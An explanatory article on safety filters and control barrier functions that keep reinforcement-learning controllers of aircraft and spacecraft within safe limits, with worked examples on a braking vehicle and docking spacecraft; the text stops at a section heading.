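# Safety filters between reinforcement learning policies and actuators in aircraft and spacecraft

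## What is a safety filter, and where does it sit in the control loop?

A safety filter is a layer of software between a controller and the machine it controls. It receives each command from the controller, checks whether the machine could carry it out and stay within its limits afterwards, and sends on either that command or a safe replacement. Interest in such filters for aircraft and spacecraft has grown with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a neural network by trial and error. A network trained this way may steer a spacecraft to a docking port well in thousands of simulated approaches and still issue a command that leads to a collision on the next one.

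### The loop and the policy

A vehicle under automatic control repeats the same cycle many times a second. The flight computer uses sensor measurements to estimate the vehicle's state, which is the set of numbers that describe it at that moment, such as its position, velocity, attitude and remaining fuel. The controller maps the state to a command, such as a thrust or a torque. Actuators (thrusters, reaction wheels, the motors behind an aircraft's control surfaces) turn the command into a force, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each command affects the choice of the next.

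About the simplest loop with a real safety problem in it is a vehicle that moves along a straight line towards an obstacle. Its state $x$ consists of a position $p$, in metres, and a speed $v$, in metres per second. The obstacle stands at $p = 0$ and the vehicle starts at some negative $p$. The command $u$ is an acceleration, and the actuators can deliver only values between −1 and 1, so that

$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

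*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses this system to compare filter designs. The system can represent a car in front of a wall or one spacecraft approaching another.

"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably for a function from the state $x$ to a command. This function is now usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and its output is the proposed command, $u_{RL} = \pi_\theta(x)$.

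To train the policy, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every step of a flight: points for getting closer to the docking port, say, minus something for fuel. The policy then flies a large number of simulated flights, at first with more or less random commands. After each batch, the training algorithm shifts $\theta$ so that commands which led to high totals become more likely. What it tries to maximise is the expected return,

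$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. One attraction for spacecraft is cheap computation. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review of 203 application papers, describe trained policies that replace a repeated onboard optimisation with a single evaluation of the network.

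### Why training alone gives no guarantee

The expected return is an average over flights, but a limit such as "do not hit the obstacle" applies to every flight. A trained policy can therefore have a high expected return and still violate the limit on some flights.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the vehicle breaks a limit. With a cost $c_t$ for violations and a weight $\lambda$, the objective becomes

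$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right].$$

With this penalty, a policy can still earn more reward by accepting some collisions. Suppose a fast approach earns 2 points more than a slow one but hits the obstacle on one flight in 100, and each collision carries a penalty of $\lambda = 100$ points. The expected penalty is 1 point, so (ignoring discounting) training favours the fast approach. Raising $\lambda$ to 1,000 reverses that preference, but training would still favour a slightly more careful approach that earns nearly as much and collides on one flight in 1,000. For any finite weight, some nonzero collision rate is low enough for the extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Very large weights can also cause problems. Hobbs and colleagues note that safety terms are hard to weight properly and can harm performance in unintended ways.

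A more principled version takes the limit out of the reward and states it as a condition of its own. Researchers formalise the learning task as a Markov decision process, a description of the states, the available commands, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a budget $d$ for the expected cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

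The designer no longer has to guess how much reward should offset a given amount of damage. But the constraint limits only the average cost, and as Lu and colleagues point out, individual trajectories may exceed the budget. If a collision has a cost of 1 and $d = 0.01$, a policy that crashes on one flight in 100 satisfies the constraint. In theory, a budget of zero prevents this, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if practically every flight has zero cost. In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of flights in a simulator that differs from the real vehicle.

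In aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours, so a training run of only a few million simulated hours will most likely not include a failure that rare.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) adds problems that more training data of the same kind would not fix. A hand-written reward may omit some detail, and the policy then learns to exploit the omission. Even with a correct reward, the policy can fail in states unlike those it met in training. Some policies instead learn to act safely but ignore their task. An overview of method families by Schoellig and colleagues lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the vehicle, as "none intrinsic".

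Penalties and cost budgets are still useful because they require no explicit model of the vehicle; the policy learns the limits from experience. Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for them where an unsafe action does little damage. But a hard guarantee, which covers every flight, requires the designer to supply knowledge of how the vehicle moves.

### Between the policy and the vehicle

The safety filter is where that knowledge goes. In the plain loop, the controller's command travels straight to the vehicle. With a filter, the policy's output is only a proposal, and the filter computes the executed command from the proposal and the current state:

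$$u_{safe} = F(x, u_{RL}).$$

Hobbs and colleagues give this mapping two aims. The filter must keep the vehicle within its limits. Subject to that, it should change the command as little as possible, which usually means minimising the distance between $u_{safe}$ and $u_{RL}$. Many filters do this by solving a small quadratic program at every step. The second aim lets the policy control the vehicle wherever no limit is at stake, whereas a filter with only the first could keep a spacecraft safe by never letting it approach anything.

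The mapping does not depend on how the policy arrived at its proposal. The same filter could sit behind a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot. The automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter sits behind a human pilot. Mark Mote, the tutorial's second author, told Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, that "we have to know nothing about what's actually at the core". The designer must still know a good deal about the vehicle, because a filter with a wrong model of the braking distance will approve the wrong commands.

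Several other techniques also stand between a learned function and an actuator, or restrict what the function can do, without being safety filters in this sense:

- Clipping trims a command to the range the actuators can deliver, so it passes $u_{RL} = 1$, full acceleration, whether the obstacle is a hundred metres away or one.
- Residual learning adds a learned correction to the command of a conventional controller, and nothing in that arrangement checks the sum.
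- A policy confined to certified actions can only choose from a list that the designer has proved safe in advance, as in the quadcopter controller of Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, where a network picks among feedback controllers that share one stability proof and no filter runs in flight.

### Constraint set, safe set and forward invariance

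To say what "within its limits" means, a designer writes each limit as a function $\varphi_i$ of the state that must not go negative. The constraint set contains all states that break no limit at this moment:

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman flies in formation at the same altitude as a lead aircraft and must stay at least 30 metres away, so $\varphi$ is the distance between them in metres minus 30. For the braking vehicle, $\varphi(x) = -p$, and the constraint set is every state with $p \le 0$, at any speed.

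A system can be in the constraint set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. The wingman, for example, may be 31 metres from the lead but closing too fast for any turn, climb or descent to help. Similarly, the braking vehicle needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop at full braking. If it is two metres from the obstacle ($p = -2$) and moving at 1 metre per second, it can stop in half a metre. At 2 metres per second, it needs the full two metres and stops exactly at the obstacle. At 3 metres per second, it would need 4.5 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.2 metres per second even if it brakes fully from the start. All three starting states are in the constraint set, although a collision is already unavoidable in the third.

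The safe set $C_S$ leaves such states out. It contains the states in $C_A$ from which the vehicle can stay within its limits for ever with the control power it has. For the braking vehicle this means a stopping distance no longer than the distance to the obstacle, $v^2/2 \le -p$, and a single function expresses it:

$$C_S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad h(p, v) = \begin{cases} -2p - v^2 & \text{if } v > 0 \\ -p & \text{if } v \le 0. \end{cases}$$

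The second line covers a vehicle that is standing still or backing away, whose speed poses no danger. At $p = -2$, speeds of 1, 2 and 3 give $h = 3$, $0$ and $-5$.

What makes the safe set useful is forward invariance. A set $C$ is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it:

$$x(t_0) \in C \;\Longrightarrow\; x(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

The constraint set of the braking vehicle fails this test under every possible controller, because the state $p = -2$, $v = 3$ lies inside it and every trajectory from there leads out. The safe set passes under full braking. While the vehicle moves forward, $h$ changes at the rate

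$$\dot h = -2v - 2vu = -2v(1 + u),$$

which is zero for $u = -1$. So $h$ keeps its value until the vehicle stops, and if the command stays at −1 after that, the vehicle backs away and $h$ rises. Under constant full acceleration the same set fails, since $\dot h = -4v$ and $h$ falls until it turns negative. Forward invariance is therefore a property of the vehicle together with its controller, a point Hobbs and colleagues stress. What the vehicle contributes by itself is *control* invariance: from every state in the set, at least one permitted command keeps the state inside.

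More exactly, the filter's first aim is to make a control invariant set forward invariant, whatever the policy proposes. For the braking vehicle, the largest such set is known exactly. For vehicles with many state variables, it usually takes too much computation to find, so designers use a smaller control invariant set inside it. This restricts the policy more, but the same safety argument still applies.

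### Earlier switching architectures, and a tangle of names

The arrangement is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that new control software could be installed in a running system without endangering the system if the software failed. Crenshaw (2008), a University of Illinois doctoral dissertation written under Sha, describes the design in Sha's 2001 paper as switching between a high-performance and a high-assurance control subsystem. The new software runs while the system stays clear of danger, and the simple, trusted controller takes over when it does not. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, traces present work on flight control and spacecraft autonomy back to Simplex. From 2014 onwards, researchers put barrier functions (functions like $h$ above) into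 quadratic programs, so that a filter could apply the safe command closest to the proposed one instead of switching controllers entirely.

Because of this history, researchers use the terms differently. Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance" for every filter, whether it switches or optimises, and list other names for the idea and its applications, including active safety, sandboxing and emergency braking. Lu and colleagues reserve "runtime assurance" for a monitor that switches to a backup controller and treat optimisation-based filters as a separate mechanism. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) keep "runtime assurance" as the umbrella term but use "safety filter" only for the optimising kind and "Simplex" for the switching kind.

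The statement "Runtime assurance depends on a safe backup controller" is correct in the usage of Lu and colleagues. It is false in the broader usage, because a filter that optimises over an explicitly known safe set needs no backup controller to define its condition. The word "safe" is also ambiguous. Krasowski and colleagues use "set of safe states" for all states that currently meet the specifications. This is the constraint set, and it includes any states from which a later violation is unavoidable.

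## What does the filter check before it lets a command through?

Before a filter passes on a command, it must check whether the actuators can deliver it, whether the vehicle is within its limits now, and whether the vehicle could still stay within them after carrying out the command. The last check is the hardest and provides most of the protection.

### Actuators, limits and recovery

The actuator check compares the command with the range the hardware can deliver and clamps it to that range if necessary. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard clamping from smooth functions such as $\tanh(u)$. Hard clamping, $\max(-1, \min(1, u))$, leaves every deliverable command unchanged. Smooth functions avoid the kink at the edge of the range but also shrink commands well inside it.

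The filter must also account for the actuator range when it checks whether the vehicle can recover. Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at 1.5 metres per second. To stop in time, it must decelerate at 1.125 metres per second squared. A filter with no model of the actuator range would treat this state as safe and command −1.125. The actuators would deliver only −1, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, warn that trimming a filter's output to fit the actuator range forfeits the formal guarantee. Their own filter leaves out the input limits, so they tuned it until the commands in simulation stayed within reasonable bounds.

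The limit check tests whether the vehicle's current state is in the constraint set. It takes little computation and needs no prediction, but it cannot distinguish good commands from bad ones because the current state is the same whatever the policy proposes.

The recovery check can. In its simplest form, the filter predicts where the command would take the vehicle over the next control interval and tests whether that state is in the safe set. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, define their switching filters this way. (Filters that optimise put the condition on the rate of change of $h$ instead.) Take the braking vehicle at $p = -1$, $v = 1$, with a control interval of half a second, which is long for a flight computer but keeps the numbers readable:

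| Command | State after 0.5 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 1$ | $p = -0.375$, $v = 1.5$ | 0.375 m | 1.125 m |
| $u = 0$ | $p = -0.5$, $v = 1$ | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| $u = -1$ | $p = -0.625$, $v = 0.5$ | 0.625 m | 0.125 m |

The actuators can deliver all three commands, and under each one the vehicle is still short of the obstacle half a second later, so only the recovery check distinguishes them. Coasting passes with no margin, and any positive acceleration, including full acceleration, fails. A state that passes the recovery check also passes the limit check, because the safe set lies inside the constraint set.

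### The safe set of the braking vehicle

For this vehicle the recovery check amounts to the condition $h \ge 0$, and the formula for $h$ follows from the equations of motion. Start at position $p$ with speed $v > 0$ and brake fully. After $t$ seconds,

$$v(t) = v - t, \qquad p(t) = p + vt - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2.$$

The vehicle stops at $t = v$, so the furthest point it reaches is $p + v^2/2$. It avoids the obstacle if that point is not beyond 0, which gives

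$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 \le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h(p, v) = -2p - v^2 \ge 0.$$

Testing full braking is enough because, until the vehicle stops, any other permitted sequence of commands leaves it at least as far forward at every moment. If full braking can't keep the vehicle safe, no other permitted sequence can. The formula therefore describes the largest possible safe set for positive speeds, and the highest safe speed at position $p$ is $\sqrt{-2p}$.

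At 1 metre from the obstacle, that speed is about 1.41 metres per second. A vehicle moving at 1 metre per second ($h = 1$) can stop with half a metre to spare. The vehicle in the earlier example, moving at 1.5 metres per second ($h = -0.25$), was certain to crash, although it had not yet broken any limit.

### A formula or a simulation

Few vehicles have such a short derivation. For the rest, designers either find a formula for a safe set before flight or have the filter test individual states during flight.

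An explicit safe set is defined by a function $h$ that the designer works out offline, so the filter only has to evaluate $h$ in flight. Designers can obtain candidates for $h$ from Lyapunov functions (energy-like functions that decrease under a particular controller), from numerical solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi equations, or from other methods that Hobbs and colleagues survey. They can test a candidate with Nagumo's theorem. Under some regularity conditions, the set is forward invariant if $h$ is not decreasing at any point where $h = 0$.

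One drawback is that the filter can be too conservative. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a damped mass must keep both its position and its speed between −1 and 1. A Lyapunov function yields an elliptical safe set that covers about 69% of that square. A mass at rest at position 0.95 would settle back to the centre without breaking a limit, but it lies outside the ellipse, so a filter that enforced the ellipse would keep the system out of that state. The other drawback is that the offline computation grows rapidly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the braking vehicle's two variables, and a trillion for the six variables that describe one spacecraft's position and velocity relative to another.

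An implicit safe set needs no formula for its boundary. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set that the vehicle never leaves under that controller. To test a state $x$, the filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If $x_b(t)$ is the simulated state after $t$ seconds, $\varphi$ the limit function and $h_b$ a function that is non-negative on the backup set, then $x$ is safe when

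$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b\big(x_b(T)\big),\; \min_{0 \le t \le T} \varphi\big(x_b(t)\big) \right\} \ge 0.$$

The vehicle must stay within every limit for $T$ seconds and be in the backup set at the end. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for a filter on a modified F-16.

For the braking vehicle, the backup controller brakes fully and then holds still, and the backup set contains all states at rest short of the obstacle. The filter must check that the simulated trajectory ends in this set. Suppose it simulated only 0.8 seconds from $p = -1$, $v = 1.5$ and checked only the limit. The vehicle would be at $p = -0.12$, still short of the obstacle, and the filter would approve a state from which a collision is inevitable. With the end condition, the filter rejects that state because the vehicle is still moving after 0.8 seconds. But with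 the same short horizon, it also rejects $p = -1$, $v = 1$, which is safe but needs a full second to stop.

In the docking study, Dunlap and colleagues chose a backup set of elliptical orbits around the target, which a spacecraft can follow without using fuel. An aeroplane cannot stop, so Singletary and colleagues chose a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as its backup and counted a state as recovered once the turn was complete.

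The simulation adds computing time. In the docking study, the explicit switching filter was the fastest of four. The implicit switching filter took 11.31 times as long, even with a look-ahead of only 5 seconds. Compared with the fastest filter, the optimising filters took 3.25 times as long with an explicit set and 13.33 times as long with an implicit one. The study recommends using an explicit set wherever a designer can find one.

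An implicit set also depends on how accurately the filter predicts the manoeuvre. If the brakes deliver 0.9 instead of 1, the vehicle needs 0.56 metres instead of 0.5 to stop from 1 metre per second, but 55.6 metres instead of 50 from 10 metres per second. An explicit formula built on the same wrong figure would be just as wrong, but a long simulation also accumulates the effects of noise and disturbances. Implicit sets can also be conservative, since they contain only the states from which one particular manoeuvre keeps the vehicle safe. With a backup controller that brakes at half strength, the filter would reject $p = -1$, $v = 1.2$, although full braking stops the vehicle in 0.72 metres.

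In exchange, a filter that uses simulation can handle a change such as a new obstacle with new parameters instead of a new offline computation. A filter can also combine the two representations. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a larger backup set, found offline, shortens the simulation needed in flight.

### Writing aerospace limits as functions

Limits on real vehicles mostly start as sentences, such as "the spacecraft shall not collide with its target". Turning one into something the filter can use often takes two steps, and Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, show both. Let $R$ be the distance between the centres of the two spacecraft and $\dot R$ its rate of change, which is negative during an approach. With a 10-metre keep-out distance, the plain limit is $R - 10 \ge 0$. The recoverable version is

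$$h = \sqrt{2a_{max}(R - 10)} + \dot R \ge 0,$$

which is the braking vehicle's condition in three dimensions. (With $R - 10$ replaced by $-p$ and $\dot R$ by $-v$, at full braking of 1, it becomes $\sqrt{-2p} \ge v$.) The deceleration $a_{max}$ is the thrust divided by the mass, less the worst acceleration that orbital motion could add. For a 12-kilogram spacecraft with 1 newton of thrust, it comes to about 0.078 metres per second squared.

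Spacecraft that dock or inspect usually also have a speed limit that tightens as they get closer, of the form $\nu_0 + \nu_1 R - \text{speed} \ge 0$. With the 2023 study's values, the limit at 100 metres is 0.41 metres per second, whereas the braking condition alone would allow about 3.7. The speed limit is stricter than the braking condition until the spacecraft is about 30 centimetres from the keep-out boundary. It is deliberately cautious, to reduce the danger from a fault and give the sensor time to inspect. For this one limit, the constraint set and the safe set are the same, so it needs no second version, provided the thrusters can slow the spacecraft as fast as the permitted speed falls. By the study's formula, this takes about 0.008 metres per second squared, a tenth of what the thrusters deliver.

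The table lists typical limits in their plain form. The spacecraft rows come from *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), where a learned policy controls both thrust and rotation. The aircraft rows use the F-16 limits of Singletary and colleagues, except for the separation distance, which Molnar and colleagues used in simulation.

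| Vehicle | Limit | Function that must not go negative |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | No collision with the target | distance − 15 m |
| Spacecraft | Slower approach at close range | 0.2 m/s + 0.0077 per second × distance − speed |
| Spacecraft | Stay near the target | 800 m − distance |
| Spacecraft | No collision if thrust fails | smallest distance during 500 s of unpowered drift − 15 m |
| Spacecraft | Speed along each axis | (5 m/s)² − speed² |
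| Spacecraft | Keep the sensor off the Sun | angle between sensor and Sun − 40° |
| Spacecraft | Component temperature | 10 °C − temperature |
| Spacecraft | Battery charge | stored energy − 1 kJ |
| Spacecraft | Rotation rate about each axis | (2°/s)² − rate² |
| Aircraft | Load factor | load factor − 0.2 g; 4 g − load factor |
| Aircraft | Altitude floor and ceiling | altitude − 18,700 ft; 22,700 ft − altitude |
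| Aircraft | Geofence | distance from the boundary, positive on the permitted side |
| Aircraft | Separation from other aircraft | distance − 30 m |

The check in the thrust-failure row already simulates a manoeuvre, which is to do nothing. The simulation covers 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit, so it doesn't protect against a collision later in the drift.

Temperature and battery charge respond slowly to commands because a torque first changes the rotation rate, the rotation then changes the angle to the Sun, and that angle changes the flow of heat or power. If the filter acted only once the component reached 10 °C, it could not turn the spacecraft fast enough. The 2024 study therefore subtracts from the temperature function a small term that grows as the component faces the Sun or the Earth more directly, so the function starts to fall as soon as the component turns towards the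 heat. The battery function has a similar term for solar panels that turn away from the Sun.

The load factor, the multiple of normal gravity that the pilot and the airframe experience, is the easiest quantity to limit. In the simplified model that Singletary and colleagues used, it follows the commanded value with a short lag and never overshoots, so the filter only has to clamp the command between 0.2 and 4 g. The real aircraft's response was more complicated, and the measured load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

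A reasonable-looking function can still go wrong, as Molnar and colleagues found with a geofence. They first built the function from the aircraft's position and velocity. Acceleration and pitch commands change the velocity directly, but a roll command changes it only after the aircraft has banked, so the filter's condition left out roll. When the simulated aircraft flew towards a vertical boundary, the filter slowed it down and would have stopped it in mid-air in front of the fence, which met the limit on paper. They then added a term for the turning rate, and the filter banked the aircraft away.

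Fuel is harder to include in the safe set. The 2023 inspection study sets a fuel budget but leaves it out, because a filter that is not allowed to burn fuel cannot enforce any of the other limits. Hobbs and colleagues suggest partly solving this by using orbits that need no thrust as the backup set and counting a state as safe only if enough fuel remains to reach one of them.

### Combining limits

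A vehicle with several limits is within all of them when the smallest of its limit functions is non-negative:

$$\varphi(x) = \min_i \varphi_i(x).$$

Taking the minimum of the margins requires every condition to hold. When only one needs to hold, as when an aircraft may be in either of two permitted zones, the filter uses the maximum instead. Units do not affect the sign of the minimum, but they do affect its size, since a margin of 2 could mean metres or degrees. The size matters for filters that intervene gradually as the margin shrinks. Singletary and colleagues converted the distance to the geofence into a time to collision.

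The minimum has a kink wherever one limit takes over from another, which causes trouble for methods that need derivatives. Molnar and colleagues replace it with a smooth function,

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i},$$

which never exceeds the true minimum and falls below it by at most $\ln N/\kappa$ for $N$ limits. The error is on the safe side, though not always small. With three limits and their value of $\kappa = 0.007$, the combined function can be up to 157 metres stricter than the true minimum, which happens when the aircraft is equally close to all three.

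Taking the minimum of several safe-set functions is riskier than taking the minimum of plain limits. If a second vehicle is closing in on the braking vehicle from behind, braking may be enough to avoid the obstacle and accelerating may be enough to avoid the pursuer, but no command does both. An explicit design has to rule out such conflicts separately, and Molnar and colleagues describe the general conditions for doing so as an open problem. A filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre has an advantage here because it tests a single manoeuvre against all the limits at once.

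### Hazards that nobody encoded

All of these checks evaluate functions that someone wrote down. If none of those functions covers a hazard, or the model leaves out the physics behind it, the filter will pass a command that leads to that hazard.

In the F-16 tests, the filter enforced limits on load factor, altitude and position, but its simplified model had no equation for airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly during some of the tests. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) in the future.

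The battery limit in the 2024 inspection study has a similar gap, because the simulation assumes that the Earth never blocks the sunlight. A satellite in low orbit often spends around half an hour of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. At the study's constant consumption of 15 watts, it would use about 27 kilojoules in that time, but the simulated spacecraft starts with only 5 to 7 kilojoules. The simplification is fair for a training study, but a filter using this model in orbit would allow attitudes and manoeuvres that drain the battery completely.

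The list of limits therefore has to come from outside the filter. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) takes its requirements from an earlier hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a mission can end in a loss, and expresses them mathematically. These include some that a control engineer might not think of first, such as pointing the antenna at the ground station during scheduled communication windows and limiting wear on the reaction wheels.

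Even a formal proof establishes only a stated property of a stated model. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed parameters for spacecraft controllers, including one for docking under a distance-dependent speed limit, and the proof checker Lean verified properties of the best designs. Because Lean's "kernel cannot check intent", as the paper puts it, engineers still have to review whether those were the right properties to prove.

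Some hazards come from the filter itself. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for the F-16's automatic ground-collision system rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Without these restrictions, a faulty navigation unit could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Designers implement many of these restrictions as operating modes and if-statements around the filter because they are not limits on the aircraft's motion.

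## How does the filter compute the closest safe command?

When a proposed command fails the recovery check, a projection filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command. It finds that command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. For the braking vehicle, the solution takes one line of arithmetic.

### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The method applies to vehicles whose equations of motion have the form

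$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes when the command is zero, and $g(x)$ converts the command into an additional rate of change. The command must enter linearly, so doubling it doubles its effect. For the braking vehicle, with state $(p, v)$, $f = (v, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$.

Let $h$ be a function that is non-negative on the safe set. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

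$$\dot h = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u.$$

The Lie derivatives $L_f h$ and $L_g h$ are the gradient of $h$ multiplied by $f$ and by $g$. $L_f h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under a zero command, and $L_g h$ is the extra rate per unit of command, with one entry for each actuator. While the braking vehicle moves forward, the gradient of $h$ is $(-2, -2v)$, so both Lie derivatives equal $-2v$ and $\dot h = -2v(1+u)$.

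The filter could require $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, so that the margin never shrinks. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe earlier definitions that did this and call the requirement stronger than necessary. The braking vehicle would then have to brake fully whenever it moved forward, even a kilometre from the obstacle. At the other extreme, the filter could require $\dot h \ge 0$ only at the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$. This is enough in theory, but the edge has no volume, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, so a filter that acts only when $h$ is exactly zero will practically never act in time.

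The control barrier function condition lies between the two:

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$, a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition is equivalent to $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, so $\alpha$ limits how fast the margin $h$ may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly deep inside the safe set, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$ with a positive constant $k$, which keeps the margin at or above $h(0)e^{-kt}$, so it never reaches zero. A function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one permitted command satisfies the condition.

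The filter then solves

$$u_{safe} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{RL}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0, \quad u_{min} \le u \le u_{max}.$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The constraints are linear in the command even if the formula for $h$ is complicated, because the state is known when the filter solves the problem, so $L_f h$, $L_g h$ and $\alpha(h)$ are fixed numbers. Each constraint cuts off part of the space of commands along a flat boundary. The remaining region is convex (it has no dents or holes), so unless it is empty, it contains exactly one point nearest to the proposed command, and standard solvers find it quickly. A proposal already in the region passes unchanged. Lu and colleagues review a spacecraft study by Zhang and colleagues that filters a learned policy's commands for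 capturing a target in this way.

### The solution for one constraint

With a single safety constraint and no active actuator limit, the filter needs no solver. Write the constraint as $a \cdot u + b \ge 0$, where $a$ is $L_g h$ as a vector and $b = L_f h + \alpha(h)$. Then

$$u_{safe} = u_{RL} + \max\big(0,\, -(a \cdot u_{RL} + b)\big)\,\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

If the proposed command satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves the command in the direction of $a$, at right angles to the boundary, just far enough to reach the boundary.

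Take the braking vehicle at $v = 1$ with $\alpha(h) = h$. One metre from the obstacle, $h = 1$, so $a = -2$ and $b = -2 + 1 = -1$. A proposed full acceleration, $u_{RL} = 1$, gives $a \cdot u_{RL} + b = -3$. The correction is $3 \times (-2)/4 = -1.5$, and the filter sends −0.5. The same calculation at other distances gives:

| Position $p$ | $h$ | Upper bound on $u$ | Proposed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
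| −3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the fourth row, the policy's command brakes harder than the filter requires, so the filter passes it. In the last row, the vehicle has exactly its stopping distance left, so it must brake fully.

At one metre the filter already brakes at half strength, although the vehicle could coast for another half second and still stop. The safe set doesn't require this. It comes from the choice of $\alpha$. For $\alpha(h) = kh$ the bound is

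$$u \le \frac{kh}{2v} - 1,$$

so at a speed of 1 metre per second the filter first trims a proposed full acceleration at 2.5 metres if $k = 1$, at 4.5 metres if $k = 0.5$ and at 0.9 metres if $k = 5$. A small $k$ gives an early, gentle intervention and a large one a late, abrupt intervention.

With several actuators, the filter changes only the part of the command that affects $h$. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a tumbling spacecraft whose rotational energy must stay below a limit. They use $h = K - \omega^T J \omega$, where $\omega$ is the angular velocity and $J$ is the inertia matrix. Without torque the energy is constant, so $L_f h = 0$ and $\dot h = -2\omega \cdot u$. Suppose $\omega = (0.3, 0, 0.4)$, $h = 0.5$, $\alpha(h) = h$, and the policy proposes the torques $(1, -1, 1)$. These torques violate the constraint by 0.9, and the formula returns $(0.46, -1, 0.28)$. The filter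 reduces the two torques that would speed up the rotation and leaves the torque about the second axis unchanged, because the spacecraft isn't rotating about that axis.

The formula leaves out the actuator limits. With a single actuator this is easy to fix, because the permitted commands form an interval and clamping gives the nearest point in it. With two or more, clamping the formula's result can make the command unsafe again. Suppose two actuators, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, must satisfy $u_1 + 2u_2 \ge 2.8$, and the policy proposes zero for both. The formula returns $(0.56, 1.12)$. Clamping the second value to 1 lowers the total to 2.56, below the required 2.8. The quadratic program with the limits included returns $(0.8, 1)$, which meets the requirement exactly. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and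 colleagues (2026) show that a filter made of clamps is exact for linear systems with safety functions that are linear apart from a constant, provided the program measures distance in a compatible way.

A second drawback of the formula is that the slope of the executed command jumps where the filter starts to intervene, though the command itself stays continuous. Molnar and colleagues remove the jump by replacing the maximum with a smooth logarithmic function. The smoothed filter never corrects less than the original, but it slightly alters commands that were already safe.

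### Why the vehicle stays in the safe set

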